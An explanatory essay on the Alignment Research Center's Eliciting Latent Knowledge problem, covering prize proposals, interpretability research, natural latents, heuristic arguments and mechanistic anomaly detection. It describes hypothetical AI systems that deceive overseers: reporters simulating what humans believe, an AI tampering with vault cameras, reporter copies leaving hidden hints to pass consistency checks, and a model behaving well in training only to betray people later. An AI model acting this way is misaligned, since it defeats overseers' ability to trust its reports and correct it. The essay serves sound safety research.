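Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed that a reporter's answers should change smoothly. Suppose a robber raises a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera, and does so faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera doesn't record it going up. The human simulator, which reported a theft the first nine times, now reports that the diamond is safe, although almost nothing about the robbery has changed. The translator reports a theft all ten times.

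To use this in training, the overseer needs a way to measure how similar two situations are, and the natural choice is to compare the predictor's activations. But the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where inserting the word "not" would be a tiny change to the activations and a huge change to the world they describe. The translator's answers would then change more abruptly than the human simulator's. ARC tried other definitions of smoothness and found none that fixed this problem.

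Three other winning entries relied on gradual change during training. The overseer trains a series of slightly more capable predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalizes only the difference between one reporter and the next. For a very simple predictor, translation may be the easiest way to answer questions, so the first reporter could be honest. After that, a small update to an honest reporter should always incur a smaller penalty than replacing it with a human simulator. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest.

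In ARC's counterexample, the predictor acquires a second, very different way of making predictions. In the Game of Life, it might start by reasoning about gliders and later add a model of individual cells. The new model contributes very little to the forecasts at first, but the reporter immediately needs a complete set of definitions for it. If those definitions take 200,000 bits and a human simulator takes 60,000, adding the human simulator is the smaller update. The reporter then translates some of the predictor's knowledge and simulates a person for the rest.

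Such a reporter is more worrying than one that is dishonest throughout, because the overseer could check it many times and find it honest. But the problem depends on the predictor being unable to convert between cells and gliders itself, since the reporter could use any method the predictor had. ARC simply assumed that a predictor would gain more by improving the new model than by learning to convert.

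### Arguments over the rules

Some participants thought ARC was asking for the impossible. One asked whether a method had to work for almost any architecture and for a broad range of questions. ARC answered "approximately" yes to both, though it would have been interested in a method that worked only for transformers, the design behind current language models. Another critic later argued that training data never fully determine the resulting model, so a solution needs assumptions about how the model is built, and no such assumption holds for every model. In March 2022, ARC put the chance of a solution that works even in the worst case at about one in three, and it wanted to find a fundamental obstacle before narrowing the problem.

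In response to a question, however, ARC said it would be happy with a method that had an exponentially small probability of producing a bad reporter, as long as that probability was small in every possible world. The worst-case standard applies to the choice of world, not to the random numbers used in training.

An entrant doubted that a reporter could pass consistency checks with an intermediate model only slightly better than the human one, since such a model would miss most of what the predictor understands. ARC replied that the most suspicious correlations probably come from the facts people are most wrong about, and that even a slightly better model might correct those. But ARC wasn't sure its counterexample would still work if someone found a check on which the translator always did best.

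The same check assumes that copies of the reporter cannot communicate. One participant suggested that a clever enough reporter would leave hints for its copies somewhere in the environment. ARC called this an important family of counterexamples that it had not really addressed, but it would still pay the full $50,000 for a proposal with no other problem.

### Telling two reporters apart

After ARC published the results, a reader asked whether anyone had suggested training many reporters and examining them to find the honest one. Christiano replied that ARC would "basically declare victory" if a person could look at two reporters, one of them a direct translator, and tell which was which. But without a clever way to tell them apart, the person would have to rely on the existing proposals, all of which had counterexamples.

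The reporter is a network like the predictor, and in Christiano's example the overseer can read all the weights and activations of either reporter too. But the overseer has no test for determining from those numbers whether a reporter is translating or simulating.

Another participant pointed out that anyone with a precise test could also use it as a penalty during training, so choosing a reporter afterwards is not really a different approach. One practical difference is that training against a test may teach the reporter to fool it, while a test that the overseer saves until the end cannot influence training. But if training strongly favours human simulators, it may produce no translator to choose.

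The reader who had asked the question suggested that translators should be rarer than human simulators, so the overseer could look for them by giving many reporters random inputs and picking out the ones whose answers stand out. ARC answered that there are exponentially many ways to modify a human simulator so that it behaves strangely on unfamiliar inputs. Each of these variants could form its own small group that still outnumbers all the translators together.

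## Reading the answer directly from the model's mechanisms

Since nobody can tell a translating reporter from a simulating one, the overseer might do without a reporter, find where the predictor represents the diamond, and read off the answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do this kind of thing by working out how a trained neural network computes its outputs and what its intermediate results represent. Christiano and colleagues concluded that this approach faces the same obstacle as training a reporter.

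In the easiest case, one neuron is active exactly when the predictor predicts that the diamond will be in the room. People could find it by looking through the neurons by hand, or by training a reporter with a penalty on the number of neurons it reads. Either method might instead find a neuron that is active when people will *think* the diamond is there, but its connections to other neurons could reveal the mistake. For example, a neuron that tracks people's beliefs should depend on the neurons that represent the predicted video.

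In the hard cases, "the diamond is in the room" corresponds to a very complicated function of many activations. To read it, people need an interpretation, which is a rule that turns activations into statements about the vault. A complicated rule can contain a lot of structure of its own. In the earlier invented example, the direct translator takes 200,000 bits and the human simulator only 60,000, so any size limit that allows the translator also allows the simulator. People who examined the simulator would find variables for diamonds, robbers and cameras, related as they expected, but these variables would come from the interpretation, not the predictor. Christiano and colleagues wrote that a reporter can easily "make up" the structure that people are looking for.

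Someone then has to decide which interpretation is correct. Christiano and colleagues expected this to involve checking that interpretations of different parts of the model fit together, and judging which interpretation is least likely to have invented the concept. Those judgments serve the same purpose as the regularisers in ARC's training methods. If people could specify all the checks and judgments, they could use them as a loss function to train a reporter or as a recipe for automated interpretability, and either would plausibly solve ELK. Without that specification, they can only hope that methods that work on today's models will also work on more powerful ones.

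This argument does not settle whether real networks are simple enough for a rough rule to work. But it relies on the claim that a flexible interpretation can find structure that the network lacks, and researchers have since tested that claim.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, a method for checking whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher chooses an alignment map, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into an equal number of new variables. Separate groups of these variables stand for the algorithm's variables. The researcher then swaps values between runs and checks whether the network responds as the algorithm would.

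One of their tasks uses four short lists of numbers, x₁ to x₄. The right output is "true" if the statements x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ are both true or both false. A natural algorithm works out the left equality L and the right equality R, then compares them. A test of L goes as follows:

1. The network processes a base input in which both pairs match, so the right output is "true".
2. It processes a second input in which the left pair does not match.
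3. The researcher applies the alignment map to both sets of activations and replaces the base run's variables for L with those from the second run.
4. The researcher inverts the map, puts the altered activations back into the base run and lets the network finish.

In the algorithm, this swap makes L false and leaves R true, so the output becomes "false". The network passes if its output is also "false". Its interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps it passes.

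This looks like stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researcher changes something inside the network and predicts the effect. Sutter and colleagues proved that it is no evidence at all if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations, so the network never loses information about its input.
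- In every layer, some set of activations would lead to each possible output.
- The order in which the algorithm computes its variables fits the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task passes every swap on every such network, provided the swapped values are ones that actual inputs produce, either directly or through other swaps of the same kind. Roughly, the second assumption lets the map recover the whole input from the activations and compute the algorithm's variables from it. The third ensures that the map can always find activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires.

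In the SmartVault, one algorithm might forecast the video using a variable for where the diamond is, and another might use a variable for what people will believe. If both make the same forecasts and the assumptions hold, both can get a perfect score.

Sutter and colleagues then checked whether such maps can be learned in practice. On a small network trained for the equality task, linear maps passed far fewer swaps in the third layer than in earlier ones. Non-linear maps, which were themselves neural networks, did almost perfectly in every layer. They even passed more than 80% of swaps on a network with random weights. One algorithm, which copies x₁ into a variable, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attributed to the maps' limited capacity.

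They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but non-linear maps passed every swap on untrained models of all sizes, down to 31 million parameters. The untrained models had random weights and could not do the task, so the maps must have supplied the solution. These models also violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

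Some of the results are more encouraging. The maps did badly when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, so testing on new cases can expose some invented interpretations. But the overseer cannot run this kind of test for tampering that fools everyone. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their scores during training roughly followed the model's own performance. This suggests that an interpretation should be trusted only if it is linear.

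Sutter and colleagues leaned towards linear maps but could not formally justify the preference. Linear maps sometimes passed more swaps than expected from the model's accuracy on the task, so they too may have learned part of the task. Other researchers have found concepts that networks do not represent linearly. Allowing only linear interpretations in ELK would assume that ontology mismatch never makes translation complicated.

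### Many explanations of one small network

An interpretation can also be ambiguous when researchers allow much less freedom. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that the researchers could list the possible explanations. Their first example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

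There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler logic gates. One uses a gate for "at least one input is 1" and another for "both inputs are 1". Another uses a gate for "only the first is 1" and another for "only the second is 1":

| Inputs | At least one | Both | Only first | Only second | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
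| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two algorithms always give the same output, but they compute different intermediate values. Someone who wants to know how the network computes XOR must find out which gates it uses.

Méloux and colleagues tried the two main strategies in mechanistic interpretability on a network with six hidden neurons. The first strategy looks for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's behaviour on its own, and then interprets the circuit's neurons. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each had an average of about 536 interpretations in which every neuron acted as a logic gate consistent with its activations, not counting those that only exchanged the labels 0 and 1. The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for parts of the network where swapping activations between inputs has the effect the algorithm predicts. They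 tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. Altogether, they found 45,702 explanations of the network, most of them incompatible with one another.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to about 910,000 with the first strategy, and from 8 to about 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation with the first strategy, and fewer than 2% had exactly one with the second. Choosing the explanation with the fewest parts did not solve the problem of multiple explanations. Méloux and colleagues also questioned whether anyone should reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron.

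These are toy networks. Training them on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. This gives some hope that models trained on many tasks are less ambiguous, but the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four tasks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. They granted that the problem might disappear in large language models, but argued that somebody would have to show why.

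Having many explanations is a problem for ELK because the overseer already has the forecast video and wants to know whether the diamond is actually there. Two interpretations that predict the same video can give different answers, just as the two XOR algorithms differ in their intermediate gates. Having many explanations may not matter if people only want to predict and control a network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues take this pragmatic view seriously, and compare the explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

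### Conditions for calling an internal state a belief

A rule for choosing an interpretation could draw on what people already expect of beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for an internal state of a language model to count as belief-like. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy.** On questions where the model should know the answer, the beliefs that people read from the state should mostly be true.
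- **Coherence.** The beliefs should be consistent with one another, cover combinations such as "A and B", and stay the same when somebody rephrases a sentence.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model should use the state to decide what to output.

The accuracy condition resembles the principle of charity in philosophy. Someone interpreting an unknown language first assumes that its speakers are right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and only later looks for their errors. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly begin with settled facts, hoping that a method that reads a model's true beliefs will later reveal its false ones.

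They argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. On any set of settled facts, "true" coincides with other properties, such as "true and easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners". In earlier work, they found that a classifier's accuracy at telling true sentences from false ones fell from over 80% to 40–60% when they added sentences containing "not". People can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should not believe that it is both even and odd. But a set of sentences that is true only in some imaginary world is also coherent.

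For ELK, the hardest state to distinguish from the model's own beliefs is one that represents what people believe. Such a state is accurate wherever people can check, mostly coherent, and available for every subject that people have opinions on. The use condition rules it out if the reporter works out people's beliefs by itself, because the predictor doesn't use the result and altering it leaves the predicted video unchanged. But a predictor that forecasts what people will say may well use a representation of their beliefs, which would then meet all four conditions.

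Herrmann and Levinstein also want the conditions to pick out states that are useful to an interpreter. They grant that a state might act as a belief inside a model even if people can't easily read it, but they would not count it as a belief. This is sensible for researchers who need something they can measure. However, it excludes ARC's hard case by definition, because the predictor in that case uses the information about the theft in a form that people can't read.

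### The case for shared concepts

ARC's hard case requires a predictor whose concepts are very unlike people's. The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the researcher John Wentworth, holds that many kinds of minds that learn about the same environment will arrive at roughly the same concepts. If this is right, predictors like the one in ARC's hard case should be unusual.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives three pieces of evidence. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which they could do only if they had already narrowed down what a word might refer to. Neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. Researchers can also merge or graft parts of different networks, which suggests that the networks represent things in similar ways.

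Wentworth and Lorell wanted a guarantee as well as examples. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the relation between the two with a latent, a variable that neither observes directly, and the two latents may be quite different. Alice's latent Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). For someone who knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
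- **Redundancy:** H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0. H measures uncertainty in bits, so either observable alone is enough to determine Λ.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container is approximately a natural latent over two well-separated regions. Either region is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one region provides almost no further information about the other.

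The main theorem assumes that Bob's latent also meets the mediation condition. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Naturalness is sufficient because Bob's latent accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. That includes Alice's latent, since she can read it from either observable, so Bob's latent must determine it. Naturalness is also necessary, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each observable, which is the redundancy condition. *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a post responding to the paper, gives another proof of the central step.

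Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other. Méloux and colleagues did not find this kind of uniqueness, and it suggests that looking for natural latents is a principled way to choose interpretations. The theorem also holds approximately. If Bob's latent fails mediation by ε₁ bits and Alice's fails redundancy by at most ε₂, Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

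Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches almost always have the same majority, and knowing the second batch's majority leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first's. The flips are independent for anyone who knows the bias, so ε₁ is zero, and the theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

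The guarantee applies only when a natural latent exists, and many pairs of observables have none. An exact one exists only if each observable determines the same value and the two are independent given that value. Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide up the observations. Even then, the theorem shows only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to find out which words refer to which latents.

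Tampering causes a more specific problem. Suppose the vault has two cameras that always show the same thing. Half the time they show an empty pedestal, and the diamond is gone. The other half they show the diamond, but in one in a thousand of those cases a thief has taken it and faked both feeds. Either feed then leaves only about 0.006 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, so the diamond's presence is very nearly a natural latent. If Bob's only latent is what the cameras show, it meets the mediation condition exactly, and the theorem correctly implies that it determines the diamond's presence to within about 0.012 bits. Yet Bob's latent contains no information about the thefts that the overseer wants to detect. The theorem limits only the average uncertainty, which rare tampering hardly affects.

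More observables would help only if some of them still reflected the theft. The evidence that networks share concepts has a similar limitation. Today's models may share concepts because they learn mostly from text, images and code that people made. This overlap may not extend to what a much stronger model learns beyond human knowledge.

Still, the natural abstraction hypothesis could be right about the models that people build. Christiano and colleagues accepted that language models might think mostly in human concepts that researchers had yet to identify. They reported that some alignment optimists expected ontology mismatch never to cause real trouble. Others expected it to matter only for superintelligent AI, and hoped that weaker systems would help solve alignment first. The Pythia results fit the optimistic view to some extent, because simpler maps were enough as training went on. Under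 ARC's worst-case standard, the likelihood of these favorable outcomes doesn't count, so the disagreement is partly about whether to rely on them.

### Knowledge that forms during a single run

Everything so far assumes that the predictor's concepts stay in the same place. If they do, people could compile an interpretation once, like a dictionary, and use it for every forecast. Christiano and colleagues described a second difficulty, learned optimisation, in which no fixed dictionary would be enough.

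Suppose the predictor is forecasting events in a particular vault and recognises what kinds of objects are inside. Within that run, it might train a small special-purpose model to simulate how those objects interact. This inner model's 38th variable might represent the diamond's position in one run and a guard's position in the next, when the vault contains different objects. The inner model can therefore contain knowledge that is not listed in the outer weights, which determine how the predictor learns.

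Translating the inner model means solving a small ELK problem for every input. Christiano and colleagues did not expect computation to be an obstacle, because a predictor of this kind already solves a learning problem on every run. If training a reporter takes little extra work in general, training an inner one should not slow the predictor down much. But if the method for solving ELK requires human effort, people cannot supply it for every forecast, so the outer reporter would have to learn enough about people to solve the inner problem without their help.

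The outer reporter also has to learn how to train the inner one. ARC wants it to learn the strategy "use ELK to train an inner reporter, then use that reporter's answers". Instead it might use ordinary gradient descent to train an inner reporter that answers as a person would, which could work just as well on the training questions. Christiano and colleagues called this the meta-human-simulator. They pointed out that people have to do a lot of research to avoid training a human simulator, and that rewarding a model only for low loss doesn't push it to make the same effort.

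Planning creates a similar difficulty. A predictor might use an inner model of the world to decide which calculations to do on a scratchpad, and the overseer would then want to translate the inner model. But the predictor might also use the scratchpad to run a new learning algorithm that acquires its own knowledge, so the overseer would have to look in at least two places. Not all internal reasoning causes this problem. Christiano and colleagues expected a direct translator to cope with a predictor that makes logical deductions, for example, because the meaning of its statements stays fixed while it reasons.

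They had three tentative ideas for the case in which the predictor trains an inner model:

- **Show people the inner learner.** Imitative generalisation, the method of searching for knowledge that people can use, might find information that identifies the inner learner. People could then apply ELK to it directly, and the outer reporter could learn from the results.
- **Ask for evidence with each answer.** If the fastest function that answers a wide range of questions well is likely to be honest, the predictor could search for such a function within the run and present its answer along with evidence of how it found the function.
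- **Rely on the outer method to carry over.** A penalty that favours honesty in the outer reporter might also favour it in the inner one. Christiano and colleagues doubted this for every penalty they had considered. For example, a penalty on reading late variables counts the computation behind them, but finding an inner reporter takes far more computation than using it.

They had a further reason to doubt the third idea for a predictor that plans. A powerful model probably knows whether a given input could have appeared in training. If it reasons about how to achieve a low training loss, it may behave very differently on inputs that could not have appeared there.

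Christiano and colleagues thought that learned optimisation might be straightforward once ontology mismatch was solved, or might contain most of the difficulty. They worked on ontology mismatch first because they needed to know how to train an outer reporter before they could say how to train an inner one. But they were sceptical of research that assumes a solution to one problem to study the other, since the two are hard to separate and studying them separately could miss something important.

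## Looking for explanations of why a model behaves as it does

ARC described the approach it found most exciting in 2021 in a short appendix to its report. Christiano and colleagues noted that a direct translator and a human simulator may both give consistent answers, but for different reasons. People expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to still be there at minute 11. The translator's answers fit this expectation because the predictor models diamonds as staying where they are, and the translator reports what the predictor models. The human simulator's answers fit because it searches for a story that a person would find consistent. An overseer who could trace these reasons could tell the two reporters apart even when their answers matched.

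Christiano and colleagues used "reason" to mean, roughly, a way of verifying that the answers are probably consistent. The crudest reason, "just because", is to run the whole model on many inputs and check the results. A better reason is shorter. For example, one neuron might represent the diamond's presence at minute 10 and another its presence at minute 11, with a strong connection between the two. That connection explains the consistency, and checking it takes far less work than running the model.

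Training would then look for a reporter together with an explanation of its consistency, and the overseer could choose between reporters by their explanations. The simplest rule would be to prefer short explanations. The translator's consistency should follow directly from the predictor's structure, while an explanation of the simulator's has to connect the predictor to patterns in the video, and those patterns to what a person would infer. Christiano and colleagues also considered preferring explanations that depend on facts about the predictor to those that depend on facts about the reporter, but they didn't know how to define this.

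Their most philosophical idea was to treat the reason as evidence for a hypothesis, H, that the predictor and the human are thinking about the same world and that the reporter matches up their concepts correctly. If H starts with a probability of one in a million, the overseer should believe it only if such a reason is more than about a million times as likely if H is true than if the reporter is random. A human simulator's consistency is weak evidence, because a reporter that searches for consistent answers will find them whether or not H is true.

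A reporter might find this kind of test hard to cheat. If it works out how to pass the consistency checks, it is consistent because of its beliefs about what training rewards, and finding that reason would reveal the cheating. But Christiano and colleagues admitted that they had no good account of what a reason is.

### Estimates that are neither proofs nor samples

ARC spent much of 2022 looking for a way to explain why a model behaves as it does. Nobody expects to prove that diamonds stay put in a network that simulates physics, and running the network many times would show that they do, but not why. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes something between the two, called a heuristic argument. It works through the structure of a problem as a proof does, but fills gaps with a default guess. If nothing is known about how two events are related,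 it treats them as independent and multiplies their probabilities.

The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The probability that a number near x is prime is about 1/ln x, which is about 1/9.2 near 10,000. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, the probability of both would be about 1/85, so there should be about 1.2 pairs between 10,000 and 10,100.

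Someone may then point out that the two events are related. If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to 2.4. If x and x + 2 were independent, the chance that neither is a multiple of 3 would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but it is only 1/3, which lowers the estimate to 1.8. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and every larger prime bring it to about 1.6, roughly 30% above the first guess. The interval contains four pairs, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. That is on the high side, but if the pairs are independent of one another, chance alone gives four or more about 7% of the time.

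A correction can also overturn an estimate. The same first step predicts about 1.2 pairs of consecutive primes, x and x + 1, in the interval. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the interval contains none. Christiano, Neyman and Xu stress that the probabilities in a heuristic argument do not allow for such revisions. Before anyone takes even numbers into account, the argument assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many such pairs.

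"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" sets out the goal of finding a heuristic estimator, a general procedure that takes a quantity and any set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. The paper lists six properties the estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, irrelevant or repeated arguments should make no difference, and it should multiply expected values when no argument connects two quantities. Simple candidates fail. One candidate always picks the midpoint of the range that can be proved. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and nothing more can be proved about them, it estimates ½ for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, but exactly one of the four products equals 1 and the others equal 0, so the true sum is 1.

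Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no estimator with all six properties, but they found informal arguments of this type remarkably widespread. They took a random sample of Wikipedia's pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, because people can also find plausible arguments for false conclusions when there are no formal rules.

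### Flagging what the usual explanation doesn't cover

In November 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* set out how explanations might protect the diamond:

1. The overseer collects situations in which the cameras show the diamond and it really is there.
2. A search finds an explanation of why the predictor so often forecasts a diamond on camera in these situations.
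3. The predictor forecasts the result of a new plan, and the diamond appears on camera again.
4. An automatic test checks whether the explanation from step 2 covers this forecast. If it doesn't, the overseer rejects the plan.

Suppose the predictor simulates physics in detail. The usual explanation for why the picture stays the same from one frame to the next might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. This explanation fails if a robber feeds the cameras a false picture, because they no longer pick up that light. It also fails if the robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The light still comes from atoms in the room, but the arrangement has not been stable, and the picture matches only because the robber studied the original and built something that looks like it. Even an atom-by-atom replica would not fit the explanation, because diamonds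 normally keep their shape by resisting small disturbances, and here a huge disturbance happened to restore it.

This method doesn't require anyone to translate the predictor's concepts. The overseer only needs to choose trustworthy situations and a pattern in the forecast, both of which people can see. The explanation can be in a mathematical language that no human understands, as long as a program can test whether it applies. The method also avoids training a reporter that could turn into a human simulator. However, the overseer learns only whether the diamond appears for the usual reason, and has to trust that this is the reason people care about.

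Even carefully collected data may include a little tampering, and a predictor may have many mechanisms for predicting that the diamond will appear. ARC therefore proposed a cautious rule. Suppose that, in the trusted situations, the diamond appears 95% of the time because nobody touched it, 4.99% because a lock stopped a thief, and 0.01% because of tampering. The overseer can't tell which mechanism is which, but is confident that the bad ones together account for less than 0.1% of cases. Any selection of mechanisms that covers at least 99.9% of the trusted cases could then be the complete set of good ones. In this example, only the first two mechanisms together, or all three, cover that much.

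For each new forecast, the test uses the qualifying selection that covers it least. If the diamond appears because of tampering, the selection without tampering covers none of the forecast, so the overseer rejects the plan. If a lock stops the thief, both selections cover the forecast and the plan passes. But if locks accounted for only 0.05% of the trusted cases, a qualifying selection could leave them out, and the overseer would reject an honest plan. ARC considered such false alarms manageable, for example by cleaning the data further to allow a lower threshold.

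The rule also depends on what counts as a mechanism. If a selection could include or exclude individual cases at will, it could always leave out the new one, and the test would reject everything. Sutter and colleagues' maps illustrate the problem with that kind of freedom, because they could fit almost any algorithm to a network.

### Honest plans that look unusual

A more serious false alarm occurs when the AI does something new and good. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted situations. Later a thief arrives and the vault stops the theft with a clever defence. The diamond is safe, but for a reason the explanation does not cover, so the test flags the defence just as it would flag tampering. A commenter on *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* thought the typical important case was wanting to do things for unusual reasons.

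ARC hoped to solve this with a second sensor. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate, and both the plate and the camera show it undisturbed. If the diamond was successfully defended, its safety causes both readings, which is also why the sensors agree in the trusted situations. A thief who tampers with the sensors fakes each reading separately. ARC would test for an explanation that accounts for the agreement in the trusted situations and for each reading in the new one, but not for the agreement between the new readings. Such an explanation should exist if a thief tampered with the sensors, but not if the diamond was defended, because then its safety also explains why the new readings agree. Whether the test works depends on details of the explanations that ARC had not settled, so it put the idea aside.

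David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, described a later proposal and his doubts about it in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). The proposal relies on the fact that incomplete tampering tends to make the cameras disagree. If the overseer deletes half the actions in a tampering plan, the forecast may show the diamond on one camera and an empty pedestal on another. With half the actions deleted from an honest plan, the forecast may also show an empty pedestal, but all the cameras should agree.

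Matolcsi considered this clever but incomplete. A plan of 40 actions has more than a trillion possible subsets, though he expected an efficient search to handle this. A larger problem is that the AI could hire people to do the tampering. Deleting some of its actions might then mean nobody gets hired, and the cameras would consistently show an empty pedestal. An honest AI could also fail the test. If it protects two cameras from a thief who wants to tamper with both, deleting half its actions may leave one camera undefended, and the cameras will disagree. ARC had no solution to this last problem.

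Matolcsi was also unsure that familiar mechanisms are always safe. An AI that behaves well in training only because this helps it gain power may later betray people for the same reason. A broad definition of "the usual reason" would miss the betrayal, while a narrow one would cause constant false alarms. He gave the example of a vault that uses a swarm of nanobots for the first time to defend the diamond. He found it hard to believe that any definition would accept this new defense and still catch tampering. His colleagues at ARC expected fewer false alarms, but he noted that it was hard to identify their disagreement because no one had even outlined an algorithm.

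### Whether explanations exist and whether anyone can find them

Everything above assumes that someone has an explanation to test. In December 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* said that finding specific enough explanations was the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk. ARC's hope depends on a conjecture it calls the no-coincidence principle. Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) describes this as the claim that every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation that, in the right formal language, is not much longer than the statement itself.

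The principle also applies to computations. A reversible circuit turns each string of bits into another string of the same length, and no two inputs give the same output. With 3 bits there are 8 possible inputs and 8! = 40,320 ways to match them with outputs. If a random circuit behaves like a random matching, it has a 1 in 40,320 chance of leaving every input unchanged. With 10 bits, the chance is 1 in a number with more than 2,600 digits. If someone finds a 10-bit circuit that leaves every input unchanged, the principle implies a structural reason, for instance that the second half of the circuit undoes the first.

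A trained network is surprising in the same sense, because random weights would almost never forecast video well. If the principle holds, there is an explanation of reasonable length for what the network does. The overseer still has to find that explanation, so ARC wants to train it alongside the network, using a similar amount of compute.

Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appear together in its training data, and any deeper explanation would have to draw on American history. A search for explanations must therefore treat some patterns as brute facts. But if it also treats "the model behaves nicely when asked to" that way, it will miss a model that behaves nicely only in tests.

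The search could also waste effort. A model may know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory before it looks for deception. Matolcsi thought the search should explain only what the model itself understands, but he did not see how to define that.

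Explanations that refer to goals are another difficulty. People can explain why a shop has food by saying that its staff are competent and want to fill the shelves, without knowing how they do it. "A competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" is the same kind of explanation, and it fits tampering with the cameras as well as it fits protecting the diamond. The overseer can't ban such explanations altogether in a world full of people and AI systems, but relying on them too much would make it impossible to tell tampering from protection.

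ARC recommended Matolcsi's critique to its readers. In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied in the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that ARC had changed its plan. It now wanted to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to accept brute facts only about data from the outside world. For example, if losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to win against a given opponent, an explanation should let people calculate that figure more accurately than they could by playing many games. A network with a trillion parameters would get a single explanation of roughly the same size, built up during training. The researcher argued that there would be no need to divide effort between important and unimportant questions when building this explanation, because an estimator could work out minor details later by using more computation. The new plan has a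 clearer goal and its failure would be easier to recognise, but it is also more ambitious.

### Tests on language models and the turn to sampling

Researchers have tested simpler versions of these ideas. EleutherAI trained language models to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to use an unreliable shortcut when it began with "Bob:", as described in its *MAD research update*. A detector had to recognise the shortcut from the model's internal state. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested many kinds of detector on similar models and found that some separated normal from unusual cases very well, but only on some tasks. These detectors gave statistical scores to internal features rather than using the kind of explanation ARC wants, which nobody knew how to produce.

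ARC tested a related task in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025). The task is to estimate how often a language model outputs a particular rare token (a word or piece of a word) when its inputs are drawn at random from a given source. If the model outputs the token once in a billion inputs, a million random samples will contain no examples 99.9% of the time. The token stands in for a catastrophic action that never occurs in testing.

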